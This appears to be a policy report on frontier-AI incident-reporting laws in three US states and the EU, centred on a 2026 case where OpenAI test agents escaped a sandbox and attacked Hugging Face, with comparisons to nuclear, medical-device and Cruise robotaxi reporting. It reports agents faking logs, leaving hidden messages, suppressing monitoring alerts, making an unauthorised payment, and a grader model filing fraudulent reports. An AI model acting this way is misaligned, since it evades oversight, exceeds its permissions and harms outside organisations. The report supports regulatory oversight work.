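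A robotaxi company must report a badly dented door to the federal government, while the states' property-damage threshold for a catastrophe is a million times higher. Still, crashes and reactor shutdowns are easy to recognize. A reactor also has detailed technical specifications, so its operator can tell when something departs from them. AI developers have no comparable description of how a model normally behaves, which makes it harder to write a list of reportable departures. The nuclear industry has not been entirely happy with its own list either, and in 2018 its trade group petitioned the commission to drop the immediate notices for events that are not emergencies.

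### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested internally how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was releasing to customers at about that time, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. Although nobody had told them to leave that environment, agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test.

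Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. This was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. Later that month, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) compared the incident with the state laws and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

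Three of the four categories are fairly easy to rule out. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no account describes a theft of OpenAI's own model weights or any injury. The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying, because it lists both carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. However, the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury.

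Only the clause on deception can apply without harm, and it requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the findings of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking the logs looks very much like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

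The behavior must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. This exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to see whether agents would fake logs or attack a real company. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

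Finally, the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They point out that most improvements in AI capability raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that this incident caused limited monetary harm, far short of mass injury or destruction. But hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody ordered, which is fairly direct evidence about a risk the statute names. Given METR's findings, the incident probably qualified. However, the statute does not specify what the risk should be compared with, and a company's lawyers could argue in good faith that the incident did not qualify.

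California took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. METR published its findings on the secret messages and the logs more than two weeks later. This timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. Under its definition, somebody has to investigate whether an incident counts as deception, or shows a greater risk of catastrophe, before anyone knows that it must be reported, but the purpose of a report is to give the authorities enough information to start investigating. In this case the facts came from OpenAI's voluntary announcement and from investigators the company had let in. California's attorney general also announced an investigation, according to Mission Local.

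The EU definition gives a different answer, but the Act may not cover both models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, which probably excludes the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to include, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. *Recital 115* of the Act also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, but recitals help judges interpret a law and do not create duties on their own. OpenAI could therefore argue that the unreleased model did the damage and that the Act did not yet apply to it.

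It is also unclear whether the break-in caused a kind of harm that the Act's definition covers. It injured nobody, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. If the agents took Europeans' personal data, that might breach rules protecting fundamental rights, but when OpenAI made its announcement it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data. "Serious harm to property" is possible but debatable. The Code of Practice is much clearer, since it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories, including OpenAI, must report within five days. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could point out that the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's own terms the Act's definitions take precedence.

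So OpenAI probably had a duty to report to the AI Office, at least for the released model, although the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking that duty until 2 August. OpenAI knew about its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest. Counting from that day, the Code's five-day deadline was 26 July. If the incident had been reportable in the states and all three laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by 24 July and to California by 5 August. The reporting periods might have started earlier, because OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May.

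### Harm or near miss

The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. None of the five sets of rules requires a developer to report every near miss. The Code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident the developer is already reporting. The states' clause on deception covers near misses only if they meet all of its conditions.

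The best reason to collect reports of near misses is that the government will learn of a catastrophe, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people, even if the developer doesn't report it. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks: unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields like biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would report theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would keep today's narrow categories for reports that require much more detail.

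Their test is sensible in principle but hard to enforce, because the developer would have to judge what the government doesn't already understand. OpenAI has suggested a more concrete rule. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

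This would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might also cover the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward, in which their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring without accessing anyone else's network, though such sabotage may be an earlier sign of trouble. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

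### The case for narrow definitions

California deliberately kept its definition narrow. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch." After the break-in, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

One argument for limiting which incidents developers must report is that regulators could otherwise receive too many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, small offices like the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have to find the few alarming cases among thousands of routine ones. Every report a developer writes during an emergency also takes time from the people trying to stop it.

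The second argument is cost. In August OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" around established companies because newcomers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He conceded that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned California's governor a year earlier that early-stage companies often cannot afford to comply.

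The reports also create a risk, because a good one may describe a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed or a way around its safeguards. An agency has more of this information to protect as it collects more reports. California's legislature said it was keeping the reports secret because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

These are good arguments against reporting every odd thing a model does, but they are weaker against reporting an attack on an outside company. Such attacks are still rare enough that an agency could read a report on each one. The costs OpenAI described came from securing and monitoring its models, and filling in a four-item form would add almost nothing to them. Developers could send minor cases in a monthly batch, as robotaxi companies do with minor crashes. Arnold and Llerena would also let developers combine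 and anonymize some reports, so that companies that look hard for problems do not suffer for finding them.

Arnold and Llerena also worry that secrecy rules in some state laws restrict what agencies can pass on to the federal government, which would usually lead the response to a national security threat. New York explicitly lets its office share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies. Illinois explicitly lets its agencies share incident reports but does not mention the summaries.

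### Public or internal models

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident does not require the model to be deployed, although OpenAI's request might suggest that the law ignores models until the public can use them. The reporting form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But almost every category of incident requires an injury or a catastrophe, which is a larger obstacle to reporting. There may be a smaller gap for models still in training, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a partly trained model may not have reached that number.

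Arnold and Llerena think that reporting laws should pay more attention to nonpublic models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face agents fitted that description. All three states already require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could give an agency some warning before an incident. But the laws set no minimum standard for the assessments, so a developer can report less by assessing less. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule.

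### Early notice followed by a full report

A shorter deadline warns an authority sooner but gives it fewer facts. The nuclear rules and the EU Code avoid this trade-off by requiring a brief notice first and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same approach when detailed reporting would interfere with stopping the harm. The states require only the early notice. New York and Illinois set a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but did not add a compulsory second report.

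After the break-in, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a four-item report would not answer: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put the agents under strong pressure to cheat, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and how OpenAI would keep the agents contained when it restarted the tests. How worried anyone should be depends on the answers, which could point to anything from a badly configured server to a model that will break out of almost any test.

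### Fixed definitions or rulemaking

Legislators can fix the list of reportable incidents in the statute or let an agency adjust it. With a fixed list, developers know exactly what they must report, and an ambitious regulator can't keep adding to it. But AI changes faster than legislators do. Arnold and Llerena favor giving the agency a narrowly limited power to make rules, partly so that it can drop events from the list when they stop being informative because everyone understands them.

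New York comes closest to this. Its new office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the act specifically mentions information from after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore demand the follow-up report that the act itself does not require. It might also be able to require reports of near misses, but a developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents count.

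California has less room to adapt. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not "critical safety incident." The emergency office can accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own, but the law does not let it add a new kind of incident to the list. Unless the legislature amends SB 53, another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would raise the same argument about what counts as deception.

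## How regulators can get complete and truthful reports

A developer can report an incident on time, write nothing false and still leave officials with the wrong idea of what happened. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in did not affect customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's own investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI was probably talking about its own customers, in which case both companies told the truth, but an official who read only OpenAI's account would not have known about the datasets. California's regulators had a similar problem in 2023 with a crash video from the robotaxi company Cruise. The state frontier AI laws are better suited to punishing lies than to catching such omissions.

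### A duty to be complete as well as accurate

American nuclear regulation has a rule against omissions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9. The first of its two parts requires that the information a licensee gives the commission, and the records the law requires the licensee to keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects." A fact is material, roughly, if it could have affected what the regulator did. A report that leaves out such a fact breaks the rule even if every sentence in it is true. So does a falsified inspection log, even if the commission never asks to see it. The commission later enforced the rule against the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio.

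The second part requires licensees to report some information that nobody has asked for. A licensee that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety or national defense must tell the commission within two working days, unless another rule already requires it to report that information.

A licensee violates this second duty only by withholding information that it has itself identified as significant, so a company that never reads its logs has nothing to report. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) shows why this gap would matter a great deal for AI. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. Most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not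 given it, and OpenAI found out in September. A rule copied word for word from 50.9 would not have required OpenAI to report the payment in June. Developers would need a separate duty to monitor their models.

The three states instead prohibited certain false statements. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its published safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois ban as similar to those in California and New York.

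These bans cover some half-truths, because a true statement can be misleading, but they don't cover a developer that says nothing. They also apply only to statements about catastrophic risk or the safety framework. If a developer wrongly told an agency that its agents had taken no data, its lawyers could argue that a stolen dataset has little to do with a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people.

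According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception by amendment and lowered the maximum penalty from the $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The exception makes sense for a first notice. Engineers who write one within hours will get things wrong, and if the state could fine them for every honest mistake, they would write as little as possible. But the developer may find out a month later that its report was wrong. Because California makes amended reports optional, an official could go on relying on an account that the developer knows to be false. A short deadline for corrections, perhaps the two working days in the nuclear rule, would fix this without punishing anyone for the original mistake.

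The EU comes closer to the nuclear standard. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This gives officials a reason to follow up an incident report with such a request, because an omission in the reply is itself grounds for a fine.

### Logs and the power to see them

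A duty to report completely is not much use unless somebody can check the report against other evidence. For an AI incident, the best evidence is usually the logs of what the model received, what it wrote, which tools it used and which alarms went off.

California's SB 53 doesn't say how long developers must keep the logs behind their incident reports. If a developer redacts a document it publishes under the law, such as its safety framework, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But this rule doesn't cover incident reports, because developers file them confidentially rather than publishing them. Illinois also requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster.

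Unlike a reactor, an AI model may tamper with the records of its own behavior, as some of the Hugging Face agents did. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (summarized in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Forlini describes an incident on 6 October in which a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A developer could therefore hand over every file it has and still unknowingly give a false account. To be good evidence, logs should go directly to storage that the models cannot alter, and preferably that the team running the test cannot alter either.

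Officials then need a way to see the logs behind a report. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand them, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand documents. Raw logs are useful because the developer has not chosen which parts to show, but they are so large that an agency that received the logs of 1,200 agents would need specialists and software to search them. It might do better to ask first for a complete index of incidents and then for the full logs of a few it chooses.

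The usual substitute for a right of access is a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. The recipient can object to it, negotiate over it or black out parts of the reply. If the authority wants more, it generally has to ask a judge. It also has to know what to ask for, which is difficult when the company has not disclosed that an incident happened.

### Employees, auditors and other agencies

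Employees can tell an authority about incidents that the authority would not have thought to ask about. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or company policy to stop them from disclosing dangers, and may not retaliate against them if they do. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

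Suppose a safety engineer sees that the company's report to the state left out the most worrying part of an incident. If the omission did not make the report misleading, the company may not have violated SB 53, and the law may not protect the engineer for reporting the omission unless the engineer can point to a catastrophic danger. A duty to report incidents completely would make the omission a violation and so protect the engineer who reported it. Adding that duty might therefore do more for whistleblowers than widening the whistleblower clause.

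Audits depend less on one person's courage. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year. In California, amendments to SB 53 removed audits that the bill would have required from 2030, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York legislators passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

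The Illinois audits will test whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little will find them easy to pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to look too closely. The audits are not designed to check incident reports, but an auditor could still do so indirectly, because California requires a framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and Illinois largely follows California's model. The auditor would have to sample alarms from the logs and check whether each one led to a report, because the reports cover only the incidents that the developer decided to report.

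Agencies can also compare what a developer has told each of them. SB 53 lets the attorney general and the emergency office share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause does not mention foreign regulators or the summaries that developers file about risks from internal use. These omissions are unfortunate because comparing reports is one of the easiest checks available. From January 2027, a developer may have to describe the same incident to three states and the European Commission. Regulators should be able to notice if the dates differ or if only one of the reports mentions a second victim.

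### Late reports about medical devices

The AI reporting duties are too new for anyone to have measured how well developers comply. The best data from an older reporting system are on medical devices. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after they learn that a device may have killed or injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The agency keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE.

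Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined medical device manufacturers' first reports of adverse events from 1 September 2019 to 31 December 2022 (*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, 2025). The more than 4.4 million reports covered 13,587 deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*). Manufacturers sent 13.6 percent of the reports late. Most of the late reports missed the deadline by a wide margin, since 9.1 percent of all reports arrived after more than 180 days (HealthDay, *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 2025).

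Many other reports had missing or invalid dates. With these included, nearly 30 percent of reports, more than a million, were late or impossible to check, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). If the dates that manufacturers supplied were honest, the true share of late reports is between 13.6 and nearly 30 percent, which is a fairly poor result for a simple deadline. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, and a report's timing doesn't show whether it was complete.

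Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports (Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025)). Most companies may comply while a few habitually report late, or a few may have had a large backlog from one or two products. Either way, the FDA could have roughly halved the number of late reports by getting these three companies to report on time. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so an agency could easily monitor each one, but one unreliable developer could also compromise much of the agency's information.

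California has a similar problem with missing dates. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but the report has to give only the date of the incident itself. An official with only that date could not tell whether the report was late. The state's emergency office could fix this by adding a box for the discovery date to its form.

An editorial published with the study argued for a bigger change, calling active surveillance essential and MAUDE a useful addition to it (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025)). In active surveillance, the authority looks for problems in data from routine medical care instead of waiting for manufacturers to report them. AI has no equivalent of hospital records. The closest substitute may be reports from the organizations that models attack, since Hugging Face noticed the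 July break-in before OpenAI did. An agency could ask these organizations to report suspected attacks by AI agents and compare their reports with the developers'.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September in his investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief," meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them in court.

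The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public. OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September, while introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and its public page listed 19 by mid-October.

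The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company." The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes the accusation as withholding and obstruction.

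By the state's own account, OpenAI did not hide the number. The dispute is about the details behind it, which an official would need to choose a remedy. Even five attacks on hospitals would call for a much more drastic remedy than eighty harmless escapes from a test environment, which would call for better containment.

The gap between 80 and 27 could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may publish only the more serious cases, may still have been investigating others, or may group several losses of control into one public entry. But the state could not test these explanations without the details it says OpenAI refused to provide.

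OpenAI denies being secretive. It says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, told the affected organizations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Much of this is true. OpenAI has published more about its models' misbehavior than any state law required, and California used some of that material in its case. However, in the statement that Smalley and Boone quote, OpenAI neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains the redactions.

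The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which were not written to deal with incomplete answers to regulators. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it improperly obtained and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state may seek a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance one for each misled customer. The court order matters more, but the state will probably wait a long time for it if OpenAI fights the case.

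In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Public reports up to early December mention no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

### Signs of an incomplete report

An official can check for many omissions without knowing much about AI. Each of the following signs is a good reason to ask a developer for more information, though none proves that the developer is hiding something.

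- The report lacks one of three dates: when the incident began, when the developer discovered it, and when somebody decided that it was reportable. A long gap between any two of them needs an explanation.
- The developer has given a different number of incidents to the public, to another agency or to its auditor.
- An outsider found the incident first, or the victim describes damage that the developer's report leaves out.
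- A reassuring phrase has an unclear scope. "No customer data" might refer to the developer's customers or to everybody's, and "no evidence of harm" means little if the report doesn't describe where the developer looked.
- The report does not name the organization that the model affected. OpenAI's public account of a model that took 24 years of hospital bed data refers only to a government statistics website. This may be reasonable in public, but a regulator should get the name.
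- The developer answers a specific question with documents that it has already published.
- Someone has blacked out passages without describing what kind of information they contained and why it had to go.
- The evidence consists of summaries or short excerpts, especially if an AI model selected them, and the developer has not offered the full logs. Periods with no entries at all deserve particular attention.
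- The developer reports few incidents but monitored only part of its training and testing. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so a low count from before that change is weak evidence that little went wrong.
- Weeks have passed and the developer has not corrected or added anything.

An honest first notice will often show several of these signs, because the people writing it don't yet know much. The same gaps are more suspicious in a report that the developer has had a month to finish.

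## The Cruise robotaxi suspension of 2023

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let the robotaxi company Cruise run cars without drivers. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned about the dragging before the company first briefed the DMV, but nobody brought it up at the briefing. The DMV justified the suspension by saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened.

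Cruise, which was about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), needed permission from two state agencies to run its robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission licensed Cruise to carry passengers, but its authorization to carry them without a driver was automatically suspended if the DMV suspended Cruise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, could not withdraw any of these permits, but it collected crash reports and could investigate defects.

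### The crash and what Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and therefore steered the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

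The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the next hours in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the utilities commission. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity, who had studied the car's data, posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where this was discussed. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras showed the dragging. It had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but employees were not notified of it until 6:28 a.m.

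Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. At 6:45 a.m. they discussed whether to add the dragging to the company's public statement and decided against it. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

Around midday, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a software fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case," meaning an extremely rare event.

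### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

| Officials | Time | What Cruise said about the dragging | What Cruise showed or sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Morning | Nothing | Full video, played twice over a poor connection |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Nothing | Full video, which kept cutting out; sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. |
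| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Nothing explicit | Disputed; uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing | Nothing that day; sent the full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m. | Confirmed it when asked | Full video, played several times without problems |

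The plan worked badly at the NHTSA meeting. While preparing for it, a Cruise lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly," and the team had drafted an answer in case somebody asked. But the video kept freezing, and at least two participants remembered the presenter pausing it after the first impact and never restarting it. Nobody from NHTSA asked about the dragging, and Cruise's representatives did not bring it up.

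NHTSA's rules required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details," but the written report Cruise filed with the agency that afternoon left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. On 10 October, Cruise filed a second report, which said that there were no updates. Cruise did not include the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after GM had pressed it to.

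The utilities commission and Cruise disagree about whether a Cruise employee offered to play the video during their phone call. The employee remembered offering, and internal messages from October support him. The commission's analyst declared under oath that the employee had not. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), he told her only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted Cruise's remote assistance.

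### Did the DMV see the full video?

The DMV maintained that the video it saw at the 3 October meeting ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that the company had shown the full video. The other employee agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

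Some of the evidence supports Cruise. On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a different recording. A DMV official reportedly objected that this was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The 12-second clip did not have nine views, so the DMV had probably seen at least part of the full video.

The DMV probably had not seen the end of the video clearly, though. When city officials watched it that afternoon over a good connection, one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time noticed the movement too, and one described it as a "jolt of lightning." It is hard to believe that DMV and highway patrol officials saw the same thing and asked no questions. The presenter also apologized to a colleague afterward for "the bandwidth issues," and some Cruise employees recalled officials looking away in shock.

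Quinn Emanuel concluded much the same, that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video and that there was a significant likelihood the DMV could not see the dragging. But it called the argument over the video "beside the point," because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud. At most, someone may have mentioned a "minimal risk condition," the technical term for a controlled stop. An official could easily have understood the term without guessing that the car had dragged somebody.

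The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day and answered the city officials' questions, which would make little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

This argument explains Cruise's conduct in the meeting better than its silence afterward. One employee told investigators that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had noticed the dragging, and another recalled hearing "we dodged a bullet." Anyone at Cruise who knew the DMV had missed the dragging could have phoned the agency that afternoon, but nobody did.

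Quinn Emanuel wrote the report for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but covers none of GM's, and almost nothing of what passed between the two companies. The report's criticism of Cruise is fairly credible because the firm was criticizing its own client, but the finding on intent deserves more caution.

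### How the DMV found out

The DMV wrote in its order that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name. That agency could have been NHTSA or one of the San Francisco agencies, since Cruise had sent or shown them the full video on 3 October. *Forbes* also reported the dragging on 6 October, citing the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise had declined to comment because it did not want another round of coverage.

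On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for the nine-camera footage by midnight. Cruise let the deadline pass and then asked to present the footage in a meeting first. On 13 October it played a recording with six camera views, which left out the low front cameras that showed the dragging best. It uploaded the 45-second video only when the DMV insisted.

At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. A highway patrol official told the company it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose such facts even if nobody asked. A Cruise vice president phoned the highway patrol that evening and told colleagues she believed she had repaired the relationship. On 23 October a political consultant warned her that a suspension was coming. Vogt called the DMV's director the next morning to plead for another solution, and the suspension order arrived at 10:28 a.m.

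### The grounds in the order

The DMV suspended the commercial permit on two grounds, the first of which was safety. Based on how the cars had performed, it determined that "the manufacturer's vehicles are not safe for the public's operation." It reasoned, in only a few sentences, that the car had increased the risk of further injury by moving with the pedestrian underneath, and that this indicated Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond properly when a crash involves a pedestrian. This is a cautious inference from one crash, although the fault lay in software that the whole fleet used.

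The second ground was that Cruise had "misrepresented any information related to safety of the autonomous technology of its vehicles." The DMV objected that on 3 October Cruise "failed to disclose" the car's second movement, and that the omission made it harder to evaluate the cars in time. It did not accuse anyone of making a false statement, so California treated an omission as a misrepresentation. The state's frontier AI law is less clear that an omission counts as one.

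The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two further grounds for suspending Cruise's permit to test without a driver, and they follow the same division. One was that safety required an immediate suspension, and the other was that an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

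The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* ordinarily required the DMV to give 30 days' written notice. But the DMV suspended Cruise immediately, and Cruise could request a hearing only while the suspension was in force.

The case also exposed a gap in the DMV's reporting rules. The state had a collision form for automated vehicles that included space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. The car in this crash was operating under a commercial permit. If Cruise read the rules correctly, a company had to send the DMV a fuller account of a crash during a test than of one during paid service. The DMV therefore relied on a half-hour meeting and a video connection to learn what had happened.

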